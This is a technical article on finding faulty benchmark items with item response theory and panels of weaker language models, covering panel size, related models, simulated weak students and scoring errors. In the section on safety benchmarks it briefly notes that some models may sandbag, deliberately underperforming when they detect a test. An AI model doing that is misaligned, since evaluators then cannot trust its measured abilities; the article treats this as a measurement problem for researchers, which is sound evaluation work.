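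| Rows | Slope error, plain IRT | Slope error, with reasoning length | Difficulty error, plain IRT | Difficulty error, with reasoning length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 28.8 | 3.9 | 18.6 | 2.3 |
| 75 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 125 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

Xu and colleagues call the plain IRT estimates from 50 rows unusable. A few items with extreme estimates can dominate this kind of distance, so many of the other estimates may have been reasonable. The most informative items also tend to be the steepest, and steep items are the most likely to split a small panel perfectly, with every stronger model passing and every weaker one failing.

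These results don't establish that 100 models are enough, because a panel of 100 or 125 models shares most of its answers with the full panel of 140, so its estimates are bound to be close to the full panel's. The results also come from a single shuffle, and another order might have given a different turning point.

Software can impose limits to keep estimates from becoming extreme. Land and Bikel kept slopes between 1/15 and 15 and difficulties between −2 and 2. Their preliminary fit used one slope for each of 32 groups of items, and two of those slopes ended up at the upper limit of 15.0. The limit determined those two values, so they show only that the slopes are steep.

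Another remedy is a prior, an advance assumption about what typical items look like. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this by randomly splitting their panel of up to 192 models in half. They chose the 25 items with the steepest curves in one half and measured the same items' discrimination in the other. Without a prior, the items kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, two tests of whether models refuse harmful requests. With priors, they kept 68% and 76%. Choosing the highest estimates favours items whose estimates are inflated by chance, and having up to 96 models in each half did not prevent this.

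### Removing models from real panels

The cleanest evidence on panel size comes from Land and Bikel, whose method flags an item when a curve that falls as model ability increases fits it better than one that rises. They sorted their 114 models by ability and kept every second, fourth, eighth or sixteenth, so the smaller panels covered nearly the same range of ability. For each panel size, they averaged the results over all possible starting points. The table gives the share of the 100 most suspicious items that had wrong answer keys, next to a simple count of failures among the ten strongest models.

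| Models | Falling against rising curve | Failures among the ten strongest |
|---|---|---|
| 114 | 98% | 89% |
| 57 | 97% | 88% |
| 29 | 90% | 86% |
| 15 | 85% | 85% |
| 7 | 71% | 75% |

Halving the panel made almost no difference. With 29 well-spread models, 90 of the 100 top-ranked items still had wrong keys. With 15 models, fitting curves was no better than counting failures, and with seven it was worse. The last row counts failures among all seven models because there are too few to pick the ten strongest. Counting failures among all models scored 80% with the full panel, so it lost only five points with seven models, while curve fitting lost 27. A team with very few models may therefore do better with simple statistics.

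These figures apply to the most obvious wrong keys among about 19,000 items. They don't show how many models it takes to recognise a sound easy item. A smaller panel is more likely to pass such an item unanimously.

The MMLU-Pro estimates in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* look more stable. The researchers enlarged their panel from 72 models to 122, then drew 72 at random with replacement 1,000 times. The new pass rates correlated with the original ones at 0.992 on average, and the new discrimination estimates at 0.973. When the researchers left out each of the 17 developers' models in turn, the average correlations with the full panel were 0.999 for pass rates and 0.997 for discrimination.

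This shows that no single developer determines the results, but the test was mild. A random draw of 72 contains about 55 different models and keeps roughly the same mix of weak and strong ones. Leaving out one developer removes about seven models on average. A correlation across 1,000 items can also stay high even if some items change a lot.

### Three sets of six models

*Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used only six models at a time but asked each one every question 20 times. Its method, BSDProbe, orders the models by accuracy on the benchmark and calculates how often each one passes an item. It then finds the curve that best fits those pass rates without ever falling from a weaker model to a stronger one. If the pass rates drop below the curve by more than chance would explain, BSDProbe flags the item for review.

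They repeated the analysis with three sets of models: six from the Qwen3 family, six from the older Qwen2.5 family, and a mix of Llama, GLM and DeepSeek models. The largest model in each set has 32 billion parameters. The smallest has a billion or fewer in the two Qwen sets and just over a billion in the mixed set. The table gives the share of items flagged, and its last column shows how often the verdict stayed the same when they kept only the weakest, the strongest and one intermediate Qwen3 model.

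| Benchmark | Qwen3 | Qwen2.5 | Mixed set | Same verdict with three Qwen3 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 56.3% | 48.2% | 57.6% | 66–76% |
| MMLU | 31.8% | 26.8% | 31.0% | 79–84% |
| TriviaQA | 25.3% | 25.8% | 37.0% | 82–83% |
| PopQA | 20.0% | 20.3% | 27.5% | 88–90% |
| GSM8K | 8.9% | 3.8% | 28.1% | 94–95% |
| MATH | 8.2% | 4.3% | 7.3% | 93–94% |

GPQA always had the highest share of flagged items, and MATH always stayed below 10%, whichever models were used. The results for individual items were less stable. On GSM8K, the mixed set flagged more than seven times as many items as Qwen2.5. If both analyses covered the same items, at least 24% of them were flagged in one analysis but not the other. Even where the rates were similar, as with MMLU (31.8% and 31.0%), the two analyses could have flagged different items.

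The jump on GSM8K probably occurs because models from different families make different mistakes, so a weaker model from one family often passes an item that a stronger model from another fails. Models within one family tend to fail the same items, so these reversals show up less often among them. A narrow range of ability doesn't explain the jump, because the four best models are within about 2.5 points of each other in both the Qwen3 set and the mixed one.

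High agreement in the last column means less for benchmarks with few flags, because a method that never flagged anything would also score well. On GSM8K, such a method would agree with the six-model verdict 91% of the time, and three models agreed with it only 94% to 95% of the time. Keeping the full range of ability was therefore not enough to preserve the verdicts.

Some of the flagged items are clearly faulty. A GSM8K problem asks how many reports Vince staples between 8 a.m. and 11 p.m. if he staples 30 every 15 minutes. The answer key gives 360, which would be right if he stopped at 11 a.m. The three strongest Qwen3 models gave the correct answer, 1,800, all 20 times, while the second-weakest gave 360 in 19 of its 20 answers.

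A flag is still weak evidence of a fault on a benchmark as hard as GPQA, where the three weakest Qwen2.5 models score between 25% and 29% on four-option questions. A model that doesn't know the answer may still choose the same option every time. Suppose all six models do this on a sound question, and each has a one-in-four chance of choosing the right option. The method would then flag 73% of such questions, because at least one weaker model would pass every time while a stronger one always failed. Land and Bikel, with 114 models, flagged only 6 of 165 questions from GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA. The methods and question sets differ, but a large panel also averages out the habits of individual models.

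### Repeated runs and related models

Running one model many times accurately shows how often that model passes an item. It doesn't show how a stronger or weaker model would do, and it can't separate the effect of ability from that model's own habits. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* also notes that repeated queries can reduce noise but don't add independent respondents.

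One MMLU item that Hu and colleagues flagged shows how strong these habits can be. Two of its options, "irrelevant conclusion" and "ignoratio elenchi", name the same fallacy, but the key accepts only the first. From weakest to strongest, the six Qwen3 models had 20, 0, 20, 19, 0 and 1 of their 20 answers marked right. Each model almost always chose the same name, so a single run would have given almost the same result as 20.

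Their sensitivity tests also include two designs that each collect 60 answers per item, one with six models and 10 runs per model, the other with three models and 20 runs per model. They compared both designs with the verdicts from six models and 20 runs per model. The six-model design agreed with those verdicts more often on all six benchmarks. On MMLU it agreed 91% of the time, compared with 84% for the best choice of three models, and on GPQA 81%, compared with 76%.

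Closely related models cause a milder version of the same problem. If ten models from one family fail an item because they have learned the same false fact, the software counts ten separate failures.

*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* plots models' estimated ability against their average score on MMLU's high school government and politics questions. The plot splits into several bands, and models derived from Mistral make up most of one of them. Models with similar average scores therefore did well on different items, depending partly on their family.

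Public leaderboards contain many such relatives. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) fitted curves to 1,000 leaderboard models, which included only 869 distinct checkpoints and 50 combinations of base family and size. The paper calls this redundancy harmless for estimating items because the sample is so large.

Whether it is harmless depends on how alike the relatives are. Survey statisticians use a simple formula for the number of independent respondents that a clustered sample is worth:

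n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Here n is the number of models, m is the number in each group, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two models in the same group, after allowing for ability. Suppose the 1,000 models formed 50 groups of 20. They would give about as much information as 345 independent models if ρ were 0.1, and about as much as 95 if ρ were 0.5. A panel of 95 is still useful, but its errors would be more than three times as large as those of 1,000 independent models.

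Land and Bikel limited the problem by choosing models so that no two had results correlated at 0.8 or above. The highest remaining correlation was 0.78, and they acknowledge that their 114 models provide less information than 114 independent ones would. The cutoff removes near-copies, but correlation is an inexact measure of dependence, because even unrelated models have correlated results when both pass the easy items and fail the hard ones.

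### More strong models cannot replace weak ones

Panel size and panel spread have separate effects, which a calculation for one easy item can show. Take a sound item with a = 1.5 and b = −2, and suppose we already know every model's ability. The standard error of the estimated slope is then approximately

1 / √(Σ w(θ − m)²), with w = P(1 − P),

where the sum runs over the models and m is their average ability, weighted by w. A model adds much to this sum only if its result is uncertain and its ability is some way from the weighted average.

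| Abilities in the panel | Standard error with 12 models | Standard error with 100 models | Models needed for a standard error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong only (1.5, 2 and 2.5) | 15 | 5.2 | about 10,600 |
| Weak only (−3, −2 and −1) | 0.92 | 0.32 | about 40 |
| Spread evenly from −3 to 3 | 0.99 | 0.34 | about 47 |

With 100 strong models, the standard error is more than three times the slope. About three-quarters of the time, all 100 would pass the item, leaving no slope to estimate. The evenly spread panel does nearly as well as the weak one on this item, and it can also measure harder items. The formula is only rough for 12 models, where perfect splits and constant items are common.

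A panel's spread of ability can also depend on very few models. Sharma and colleagues analyzed 29 models on Humanity's Last Exam and estimated an unusually low ability for GPT-4o, about −1.8, with a wide margin of error. They suspect that low or inconsistent results made the estimate unstable. If a model like this is nearly the only weak one in a panel, the estimates for the easiest items depend heavily on it.

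None of the resampling studies described here removed only the weak models and then re-estimated the items. Land and Bikel deliberately kept the range of ability, Xu and colleagues removed models at random, and Hu and colleagues removed models from the middle. Truong and colleagues varied one end of the range, but by excluding large models.

Researchers could test the effect of the spread in ability directly, using the individual answers that Land and Bikel have released. They would analyse the items once without the weakest third of the 114 models and once without a third chosen at random, repeating the random choice many times. Both panels would have 76 models, so a difference between them would come from spread. Researchers should keep each model's ability fixed at its full-panel value, because estimating it again would change the scale. People would also need to label a sample of items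 as sound, wrongly keyed or answerable from a surface cue, without seeing how the models did.

If the theory is right, removing the weakest third of the models would leave many more easy items that every remaining model answers correctly than removing a random third would, and the sound items among them would be hard to distinguish from giveaways. Wrong keys should remain easier to find, because most of the evidence for them comes from strong models. If random removal did as much damage, the main problem would be the number of models, and adding more frontier models would help fix it.

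## Experiments with deliberately weak respondents

Many benchmark panels contain weak models only because someone happened to have tested them. Researchers can also obtain weak respondents on purpose by choosing small or old models, stopping a model's training early, damaging its training data, training it to answer at a chosen level, hiding part of the question, or telling a strong model to act as a weak student. Most of these methods come from work on predicting how students will do on new exam questions, so their results don't carry over directly to AI benchmarks.

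### Small models and early checkpoints

Vania, Htut and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory*, wanted to know which of 29 English-language datasets could still separate the strongest models of the time. They worried that strong models alone would give a poor IRT fit, so they added weaker ones. Twelve of their 18 models were small ones pretrained on between 1 million and 1 billion words of text. They trained all 18 on each dataset and saved five checkpoints of each model, after 1%, 10%, 25% and 50% of the maximum number of training steps and at the model's best point. This gave 90 answers per item.

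With this panel, only about 4% of the items were constant. SNLI and MNLI, which test whether one sentence follows from another, could barely distinguish the best models, but many of their items were easy and highly discriminating according to the fit. A panel of the best models could not have shown that these items still worked.

A checkpoint's strength depends on the dataset as well as on the percentage. CommitmentBank, another inference dataset, has 250 training examples, and MNLI has 392,702. Given the number of passes through the data that Vania and colleagues allowed, a model at 1% had processed between 25 and 100 examples for CommitmentBank and between about 12,000 and 39,000 for MNLI. The first model may have learned almost nothing about the task, while the second may already be fairly good at it. A nearly untrained model may also give every item the same label and so get the items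 with that label right, as happened in bAbI with a habit of answering "wolf".

Using small or old models is simpler but, as on the Indian benchmark, size is a poor guide to weakness. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* tested 42 models on four-option reading questions from Cambridge English exams. Qwen3-0.6B answered 47% correctly, while the older Qwen2.5-1.5B, with more than twice as many parameters, scored only 21%. GPT-3.5-Turbo, once a leading commercial model, scored 64%, while Qwen3-4B, which can run on a laptop, scored 76%.

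### Damaged training data

In *Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns*, Lalor, Wu and Yu (2019) built "artificial crowds" that included many deliberately weak respondents. They trained 1,000 small neural networks for each of two tasks, one using SNLI and the other classifying phrases from film reviews as positive or negative. They gave each network a random part of the training data, with some of the correct labels replaced by wrong ones. Networks with less data and more wrong labels became weaker.

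All the networks for a task have the same structure and can only output one of the allowed labels, so none of them fails because of its answer format, which is an advantage over a panel of unrelated models.

Lalor and colleagues compared the networks with the crowd workers from their earlier studies, who had labelled a sample of the same items. The networks' difficulty estimates had a rank correlation with the workers' of 0.41 for inference and 0.33 for sentiment. A more complex type of network raised these to 0.50 and 0.39. Estimates from two halves of the human crowd correlated at about 0.99, so the gap comes from differences in which items were hard for networks and for people, not from noise in the human data. Lalor and colleagues used the one-parameter version of IRT, which gives every item the same slope, so their results don't show how items differ in discrimination.

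Networks like these might be good at exposing surface cues because they learn from examples from the same dataset, and a simple cue can take fewer examples to learn than the task itself. The experiment didn't test this. The method needs a large training set for the task, which many current benchmarks don't have.

### Training a model to answer at a given level

A model can also learn to make students' mistakes if there are enough student answers to learn from. Maeda (2024), in *Field-Testing Multiple-Choice Questions With AI Examinees*, used 466 English grammar questions that American pupils had answered, with an average of about 3,160 pupils per question. Maeda trained 61 copies of a language model to reproduce the pupils' IRT curves on 396 of the questions, one copy for each ability from −3 to 3 in steps of 0.1. Maeda then had the copies answer the other 70 questions and used those answers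 to estimate the questions' slopes.

The estimated slopes had a correlation of 0.50 with the slopes from real pupils, compared with only 0.04 when the slope was predicted directly from the text. However, the method failed on 11 of the 70 questions, giving a slope near zero or negative regardless of the true value. A team using it to find faulty questions would have wrongly suspected some of these.

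*Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Ormerod, 2026) replaced the 61 copies with a single model and put the ability level in the prompt, using 20 labels from "Critical" to "Exemplary". The model was trained on 754,000 answers to 275 English questions for sixth-grade pupils. For each level, it learned to assign each option a probability equal to the share of pupils at that level who chose it. The 14-billion-parameter version, the largest tested on these questions, did best, with correlations of 0.45 for discrimination and 0.50 for difficulty.

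*Multimodal Item Parameter Estimation using Simulated Response Probabilities* (Ormerod and Kim, 2026) applied the idea to 4,848 mathematics questions with 13.9 million answers. The correlation for difficulty rose to 0.85 on questions built from templates that the model had not seen in training. The subject, the model and the amount of data all changed, so it is unclear which caused the improvement.

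These models do answer differently at different levels, but they are of little use for checking a new AI benchmark. They need thousands of student answers to very similar questions. They also can't find wrong answer keys, at least in Ormerod and Kim's version, where the prompt includes the correct answer. The curve Ormerod and Kim fit at the end also rules out negative slopes.

### Strong models told to act weak

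Asking one strong model to answer as a weak student would be much cheaper. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* tested this on 793 exam questions whose discrimination values had been measured on real students. Each of the 42 models answered the questions under four prompts: one with no role, and three that told it to act as a weak, average or good student.

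Playing a weak, average or good student hardly changed the models' scores. On average, models scored 0.56 percentage points higher as good students than as weak ones. GPT-5.5 got 96.1% as a weak student and 96.3% as a good one. Accuracy rose from weak to average to good in only 8 of the 42 models. Chance alone would produce that order in about seven, because three scores can fall in six orders.

The study then tried two ways of estimating how well each question discriminates between students. The first was to show a model the question and its correct answer and ask it to estimate the discrimination value. Across 168 combinations of model and prompt, the best rank correlation with the values from student data was 0.152, and the median was −0.035. Comparing only questions at the same level of English gave a best correlation of 0.172 and a median of 0.012. The best figures overstate how well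 this method works, because they were picked from 168 results after the fact.

Showing the models some examples with known values helped less than it seemed to. Four examples raised GPT-5.5's overall correlation from 0.129 to 0.263, but its correlation within a level fell from 0.103 to 0.038. The model had learned the typical range of the values and the average difference between levels, but not which questions within a level discriminate better.

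The second way was to treat each of the 168 sets of answers as a simulated respondent and calculate each question's item-rest correlation. This worked better, with a rank correlation of 0.255 overall and 0.231 within a level. Nearly all of the signal came from using different models, and the role prompts added very little. The 42 models without any role reached 0.210 within a level, while the four versions of a single model averaged −0.006.

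A within-level correlation of 0.231 is low, but it has some practical value. According to the study, a reviewer who read the fifth of the questions with the lowest simulated discrimination (about 159) would see 41% of the questions that discriminate poorly among students, twice as many as in a random fifth. But 74% of the questions the reviewer read would not belong to that group.

### Why acting weak differs from being weak

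A weak model fails a question because it can't work out the answer, but a strong model told to act weak usually still can, so its mistakes depend on what it predicts a weak student would get wrong. This matters most for items that leak their answers. A weak model can reveal the leak by passing, but a strong model playing a weak student knows the answer with or without the leak, so we can't use its results to detect the leak.

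In *HACHIMI-II*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) use the term "competence leakage" for the visible effect of a model using knowledge that the student it plays is supposed to lack. They had a large Qwen model play students from several exam datasets. On a Brazilian science exam, the role-played students averaged about 82%, while the real ones averaged 39%. On Chinese mathematics questions for third-grade pupils, the role-played pupils instead scored lower than the real ones, at about 50% compared with 83%. In both cases, the role-played students were also much more alike than the real ones.

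For example, one of the Chinese questions asks for the average speed of a student who walks 300 metres at 10 metres a minute and returns at 15. The right answer is 12, because the slower half takes longer. The real pupil got it wrong, but all three role-playing methods produced the right answer.

Jiang and colleagues' system therefore gives the model a pupil's earlier results and asks it instead to predict, in the third person, what the pupil will do next. For this question it predicted that the pupil would average the two speeds and answer 12.5. The simulated averages also moved close to the real ones, to 83% for the Chinese questions and 38% for the Brazilian exam.

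Predictions of individual answers are still much less accurate than predictions of averages. On the Chinese questions, the simulated and real pupils agreed on right or wrong in 75% of cases. The real pupils got 83% right, so always predicting a right answer would have matched them in 83% of cases. On the Brazilian exam, the system was correct in 63% of cases, and always predicting failure would have been correct in 61%. An item's discrimination depends on which students fail it, so accurate averages are not enough to estimate it.

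Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, describe an experiment with more than 20 models in which the most capable ones were particularly bad at suppressing their knowledge. Similarly, in *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026), most of the models weaker at mathematics simulated students better than stronger models did. Difficulty estimates from the best simulations correlated at 0.75 to 0.82 with the real difficulty of mathematics questions, depending on the school grade. The simulations were much worse at reproducing specific mistakes. The most common wrong answer among simulated students matched that of real students on only 31% to 47% of the questions, which is not far above chance.

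Hiding part of the question is a more genuine way to weaken a strong model, because the model can't use text it never received. Xiong and colleagues describe work by Dueñas, Jimenez and Ferro, who removed increasing amounts of text from medical exam questions and raised the randomness of ChatGPT's answers. The best single measure from this work correlated only about 0.29 with difficulty for human examinees. If the model still reliably finds the right option with text missing, either the remaining text reveals the answer or the model has memorized the question.

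### A weak side inferred from the answers

In *MetaEval*, Wang, Wu and colleagues define discrimination as the difference between how plausible the right answer is to a model that can solve an item and to one that can't. They took the answers of 213 models from a public leaderboard, fitted a formula to 80% of them, and inferred both values from that fit, without making any weak models.

In the formula, a model is in one of two states for each item, "known" or "unknown". In the unknown state, it chooses option k with a probability proportional to exp(bₖ), where bₖ is the option's basic appeal. In the known state, the right option gets an extra amount d, so its weight becomes exp(bₖ + d). This d is the item's discrimination. The chance that a model is in the known state is

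1 / (1 + exp(−α·θ)),

where θ describes the model's abilities and α describes how much the item depends on each of them.

If an item has four equally appealing options, a model in the unknown state picks the right one 25% of the time. A model in the known state picks it 71% of the time if d = 2 and 4% of the time if d = −2. In a leaky item, the right option would be so appealing that models choose it even in the unknown state, so d could be close to zero.

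That distinction is useful only if some models fail the item. If every model passes, the answers are equally consistent with a giveaway (high appeal and d = 0) and a sound item that every model has mastered (ordinary appeal and a large d). Inferring an "unknown" state therefore can't replace testing models weak enough to be in that state.

The formula alone doesn't determine the sign of d, or which state belongs to the more capable models. If we reverse the signs of α and d and add the old d to the appeal of the right option, the two states swap names and every answer keeps the same probability. Still, negative values seem to be meaningful in practice. Wang and colleagues found many of them in GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, and the items with the lowest values ranked the models partly in reverse of the overall order. These items would be worth checking for wrong answer keys and tempting wrong options.

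### Agreement with students is a different test

Several of these experiments measure success by agreement with the discrimination found among students.

| Source | Respondents | Questions | Correlation with discrimination among students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maeda | 61 trained copies | 70 | 0.50 |
| Ormerod | One trained model, 20 levels | 275 | 0.45 |
| *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* | 42 models, four prompts each | 793 | 0.26 |
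| The same study | Best direct prediction | 793 | 0.15 |

The rows aren't strictly comparable because the subjects differ, the last two figures are rank correlations, and only the first two methods learned from student answers.

More importantly, none of these figures measures how well the questions separate AI models. The 42 models in the reading study scored between 12% and 96%, so the questions did separate them. The modest correlation means that the questions that best separated the models were often not the ones that best separated the students. This is unsurprising, since students and models fail for different reasons. For example, students may get a question wrong because they read too quickly, while even a small model processes every word.

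Strong agreement with students wouldn't show that the questions can distinguish between strong models either. GPT-5.5 passes 96% of the reading questions, so most of them can't separate it from an equally good model, however well they separate students. Student data still matter if the benchmark's scores are supposed to mean the same as scores on a human exam, and they can show that an item has a correct answer key even when every model passes it.

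### Failing for the wrong reason

A weak model helps only if it fails because it lacks the ability the item is meant to measure. In the reading study, Qwen2.5-0.5B scored about 12% on four-option questions. Random guessing would average 25% and would very rarely score below 20% over 793 questions. The model had to reason step by step and put its final answer in a special box, and a model this small probably often failed to produce an answer the scoring software could read. If its readable answers were random guesses, they made up fewer than half of its responses.

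Failures like this create false discrimination. In a panel of 15 equally able models, five might give unreadable answers half the time. If each model passes a giveaway item 99% of the time when its answer is readable, the ten models with consistently readable answers pass it 99% of the time, and the other five pass it about 50% of the time. Those five also score much lower on the rest of the test, so the giveaway gets an item-rest correlation of about 0.6. By the usual rules of thumb, this is an excellent item, even though the models don't differ in ability and almost any model could pass it.

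A limit on input length can have a similar effect. The models that Vania and colleagues used could typically read only 512 tokens at once (a token is a word or part of a word), so the researchers left out datasets with longer texts. If they had shortened the texts to fit, they could have cut the passage that contained the answer. On a panel that mixes such models with newer ones, long items would look more discriminating than short ones even if they were no better.

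The type of question also affects how well an item separates strong models from weak ones. Vania and colleagues found the highest discrimination in datasets where the model must pick out a stretch of text from a passage, but they caution that this may be due to the large number of possible answers rather than a better test of understanding. If a strong model answers correctly 95% of the time and a weak one guesses, the gap is 45 points with two options and 70 with four. When the answer could be any phrase in a passage, guessing almost never works and the gap is close to 95.

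Refusals can distort the results in either direction. For example, some models may decline to answer a harmless chemistry question because it mentions a poison. If the scoring rule counts refusals as wrong answers, the item appears to discriminate well when the weaker models refuse, and appears to have a wrong answer key when the stronger ones do.

### Weak at what?

On a safety benchmark, the "right" answer may be a refusal, and a less capable model isn't necessarily less safe. A small model may refuse nearly everything, while a very capable one may help with harmful requests because its developers removed its restrictions. Adding small models to the panel therefore doesn't guarantee that it includes models that are weak on safety.

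It isn't clear that safety is a single ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated how well models did on each of eight safety benchmarks and looked for common factors behind the results. One factor explained only 47% of the variation between models. Three factors, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Refusal strictness had a correlation of 0.65 with contextual harm but only 0.01 with truthfulness.

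HarmBench and SORRY-Bench reward models for refusing harmful requests, while OR-Bench-Hard rewards them for answering harmless requests that look harmful. Models that did well on either of the first two tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. A model's strictness can therefore make it one of the strongest respondents for one kind of item and one of the weakest for the other.

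Mixing harmful and harmless requests in one analysis can make sound items look faulty. Suppose a test has 300 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. Half the models are strict, refusing 90% of the harmful requests but answering only 50% of the harmless ones. The other half are lenient, refusing 50% of the harmful requests and answering 90% of the harmless ones. The strict models average 320 points and the lenient ones 240, because refusal is the correct response to most of the items. Each harmless request then has an item-rest correlation of about −0.43, as if its answer key were wrong. If the test had 100 harmful requests and 300 harmless ones instead, the harmful requests would look faulty.

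## How to run an item check with weaker models

In an item check, a team runs every benchmark item on a panel of models of varying ability and uses the results to choose which items a person should read. Most of the work comes before the team calculates any statistics. If the team ranks the models on the wrong trait, or its software can't parse the models' answers, the item statistics will look precise but mean little.

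### Decide what the benchmark is for

Whether to keep a sound item that every strong model passes depends on the benchmark's purpose. The item belongs in a benchmark whose scores people quote as levels of performance, but it adds nothing to one that only has to rank the five leading models. A laboratory that tracks a model through training needs easy items most, since the model starts out weak. Faulty items are a problem in all three cases, so the search for them is the same.

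### Rank the models by outside evidence

The panel needs models that range from low to high on the trait the benchmark measures. When Land and Bikel shrank their panel, about 30 well-spread models still found the most obvious wrong answer keys. Weak models work better than strong models told to act weak.

A different test of the same trait should determine which models count as strong. If researchers rank the models by their scores on the benchmark itself, a bias that runs through the whole test, such as bAbI's reward for answering "wolf", will distort the ranking and make the biased items look good.

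A ranking of models by general capability can be wrong for the quality that the items test. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had language models judge how 49 models handled emotional-support conversations. From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the score for knowing when not to give advice fell by 2.44 points on a ten-point scale, while the average over all nine qualities scored fell by 0.32. A team testing items about restraint would put these two models in the wrong order if it ranked them by general capability, and could then mistake sound items for wrongly keyed ones. An instruction to listen and not solve the problem raised GPT-5's score for restraint by 3.46 points, above GPT-4.1's usual level, so the outside ranking should come from models given instructions similar to those used in the item check.

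*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) counts a safe response as a pass, so "ability" means safe behavior and a discriminating item separates safer models from less safe ones. Such a panel needs unsafe models at its weak end, whatever their size. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues add that some models may sandbag, or do badly on purpose when they detect a test. A strong model that sandbags would end up among the weak ones for a reason unrelated to the items.

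### Run the items with the question missing

Next, the team runs a baseline to measure how well a model can score without doing the task. For multiple-choice items, the team shows the models only the options. For other items, it can hide the passage or the picture. It should also calculate the score of a program that always gives the most common answer. Such a program scored 85.5% on the Indian benchmark's contradiction items.

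Strong models do surprisingly well on such baselines. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the options from three benchmarks. GPT-5 got 55.7% right on ARC, a set of school science questions. Sometimes a model used a shallow cue, as with a question that asked what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction and had four options: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly picked the car engine because it was the only thing not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model no longer found the answer.

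In other cases the models inferred the question from the options. When a model guessed the missing ARC question before choosing an option, its guess matched the real question 83% of the time if it then chose the right option and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one. A correct answer from the options alone therefore doesn't prove that an item is faulty, since reconstructing a science question takes some knowledge of science.

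*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) turns this distinction into a rule. The toolkit prompts three strong models to answer from the options alone and to guess the question. It flags the item only if the majority answer is right and the guessed question differs from the real one.

When a weak model answers correctly from the options alone, it should be more likely than a strong model to be relying on a simple cue, because it is less able to reconstruct the question. It may also have guessed correctly. If three unrelated models guess among four options, all three will be right on about one item in 64, so the check would flag about 16 sound items in a benchmark of 1,000. Shuffling the options and repeating the run removes some of these false flags, including those caused by a habit of choosing the first option.

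### Separate wrong answers from unreadable ones

The team should record each answer as right, wrong or unreadable, and read a sample of those marked wrong. Small models in particular may be marked wrong because of their formatting. *VAREX* (2026), a benchmark on extracting data from documents, found that models with fewer than 4 billion parameters failed mostly because of the output format. Some returned the template instead of filling it in. These failures rose from 2–3% with simple templates to 68–69% with templates that used reusable definitions. A 2-billion-parameter model trained for extraction had no such failures, so a small model can learn the format.

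Strong models can also fail to follow the answer format. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, tested 36 models on 15 tasks and asked each to end with a line giving its final answer. On mathematics problems with free-form answers, Llama-3 70B broke the format more than 60% of the time, which lowered its accuracy by 29 percentage points.

Even a readable answer can fail to match the key because of its wording. On multiple-choice tasks, such mismatches lowered Qwen-3 32B's score by 23 points and its rank by about 18 places. Scoring a panel this way could place one of its strongest models among the weak ones.

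A second scoring method helps find such errors. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a small model to classify whether an answer matches the key. On MMLU, it agreed with their reference labels 98.5% of the time, versus 88.1% for a program that searches for the answer line. A larger language model produced those labels, and human reviewers confirmed 97.5% of the ones they checked.

### Run each model more than once

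Repeated runs show whether a model passes an item reliably or only sometimes. With ten runs, the standard error of a model's pass rate on an item is at most 0.16. Ten runs of one model shouldn't count as ten models, because they share that model's strengths and weaknesses.

A provider may also change a model partway through the check without changing its name. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues show that IRT can help detect this from the model's answers. Running the whole panel within a few days and recording the model versions reduce the risk.

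### Six items and eight models

The invented example below has four strong and four weak models. A model passes an item if it answers it correctly in most of its runs. The second column gives the number of strong models that pass, then the number of weak ones, so 4/2 means all four strong models and two weak models pass.

| Item | Strong/weak passes | High minus low | Chance if ability made no difference | What to do first |
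|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4/4 | 0 | – | Look for cues or a leaked answer |
| B | 4/0 | 1.0 | 1 in 70 | Keep as sound but saturated |
| C | 4/2 | 0.5 | 6 in 28 | Keep as sound but saturated |
| D | 0/2 | −0.5 | 6 in 28 | Check the key |
| E | 0/0 | 0 | – | Check the key or hold in reserve |
| F | 2/2 | 0 | – | Look for noise or ambiguity |

With results from only the strong models, items A, B and C would look identical, and so would D and E. The strong models differ only on item F, so a team choosing items that separate those models would keep F and drop the rest, even though the strong models do no better on F than the weak ones.

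The fourth column shows how little eight models prove. Four of the eight models pass item B. If ability made no difference, any four models would be equally likely to be the ones that pass. There are 70 ways to choose four models from eight, and only one of them is the four strong models. For item C, two models fail. There are 28 possible pairs, and six of them consist of two weak models. The same count applies to the two models that pass item D. (These are one-sided chances, because they count only results that lean in the observed direction.)

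In a large benchmark, such patterns will often arise by chance. Of 1,000 items that six of the eight models pass, about 214 would look like item C even if ability had no effect on any of them. Chance patterns quickly become rarer with a bigger panel. If all eight strong models and four of eight weak ones pass, the chance of that pattern is 1 in 26. With all twelve strong models and six of twelve weak ones, it is about 1 in 146. All these figures are too optimistic if the models are related. The table should therefore be used only to choose which items to read first.

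**Item A.** Items that every model passes, like this one, are common even when the panel includes very small models. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) gave 1,485 problems from five benchmarks to 31 models, the smallest with 0.5 billion parameters. All 31 models passed the same 17.3% of the problems. The options-only results help decide which of these items to read first.

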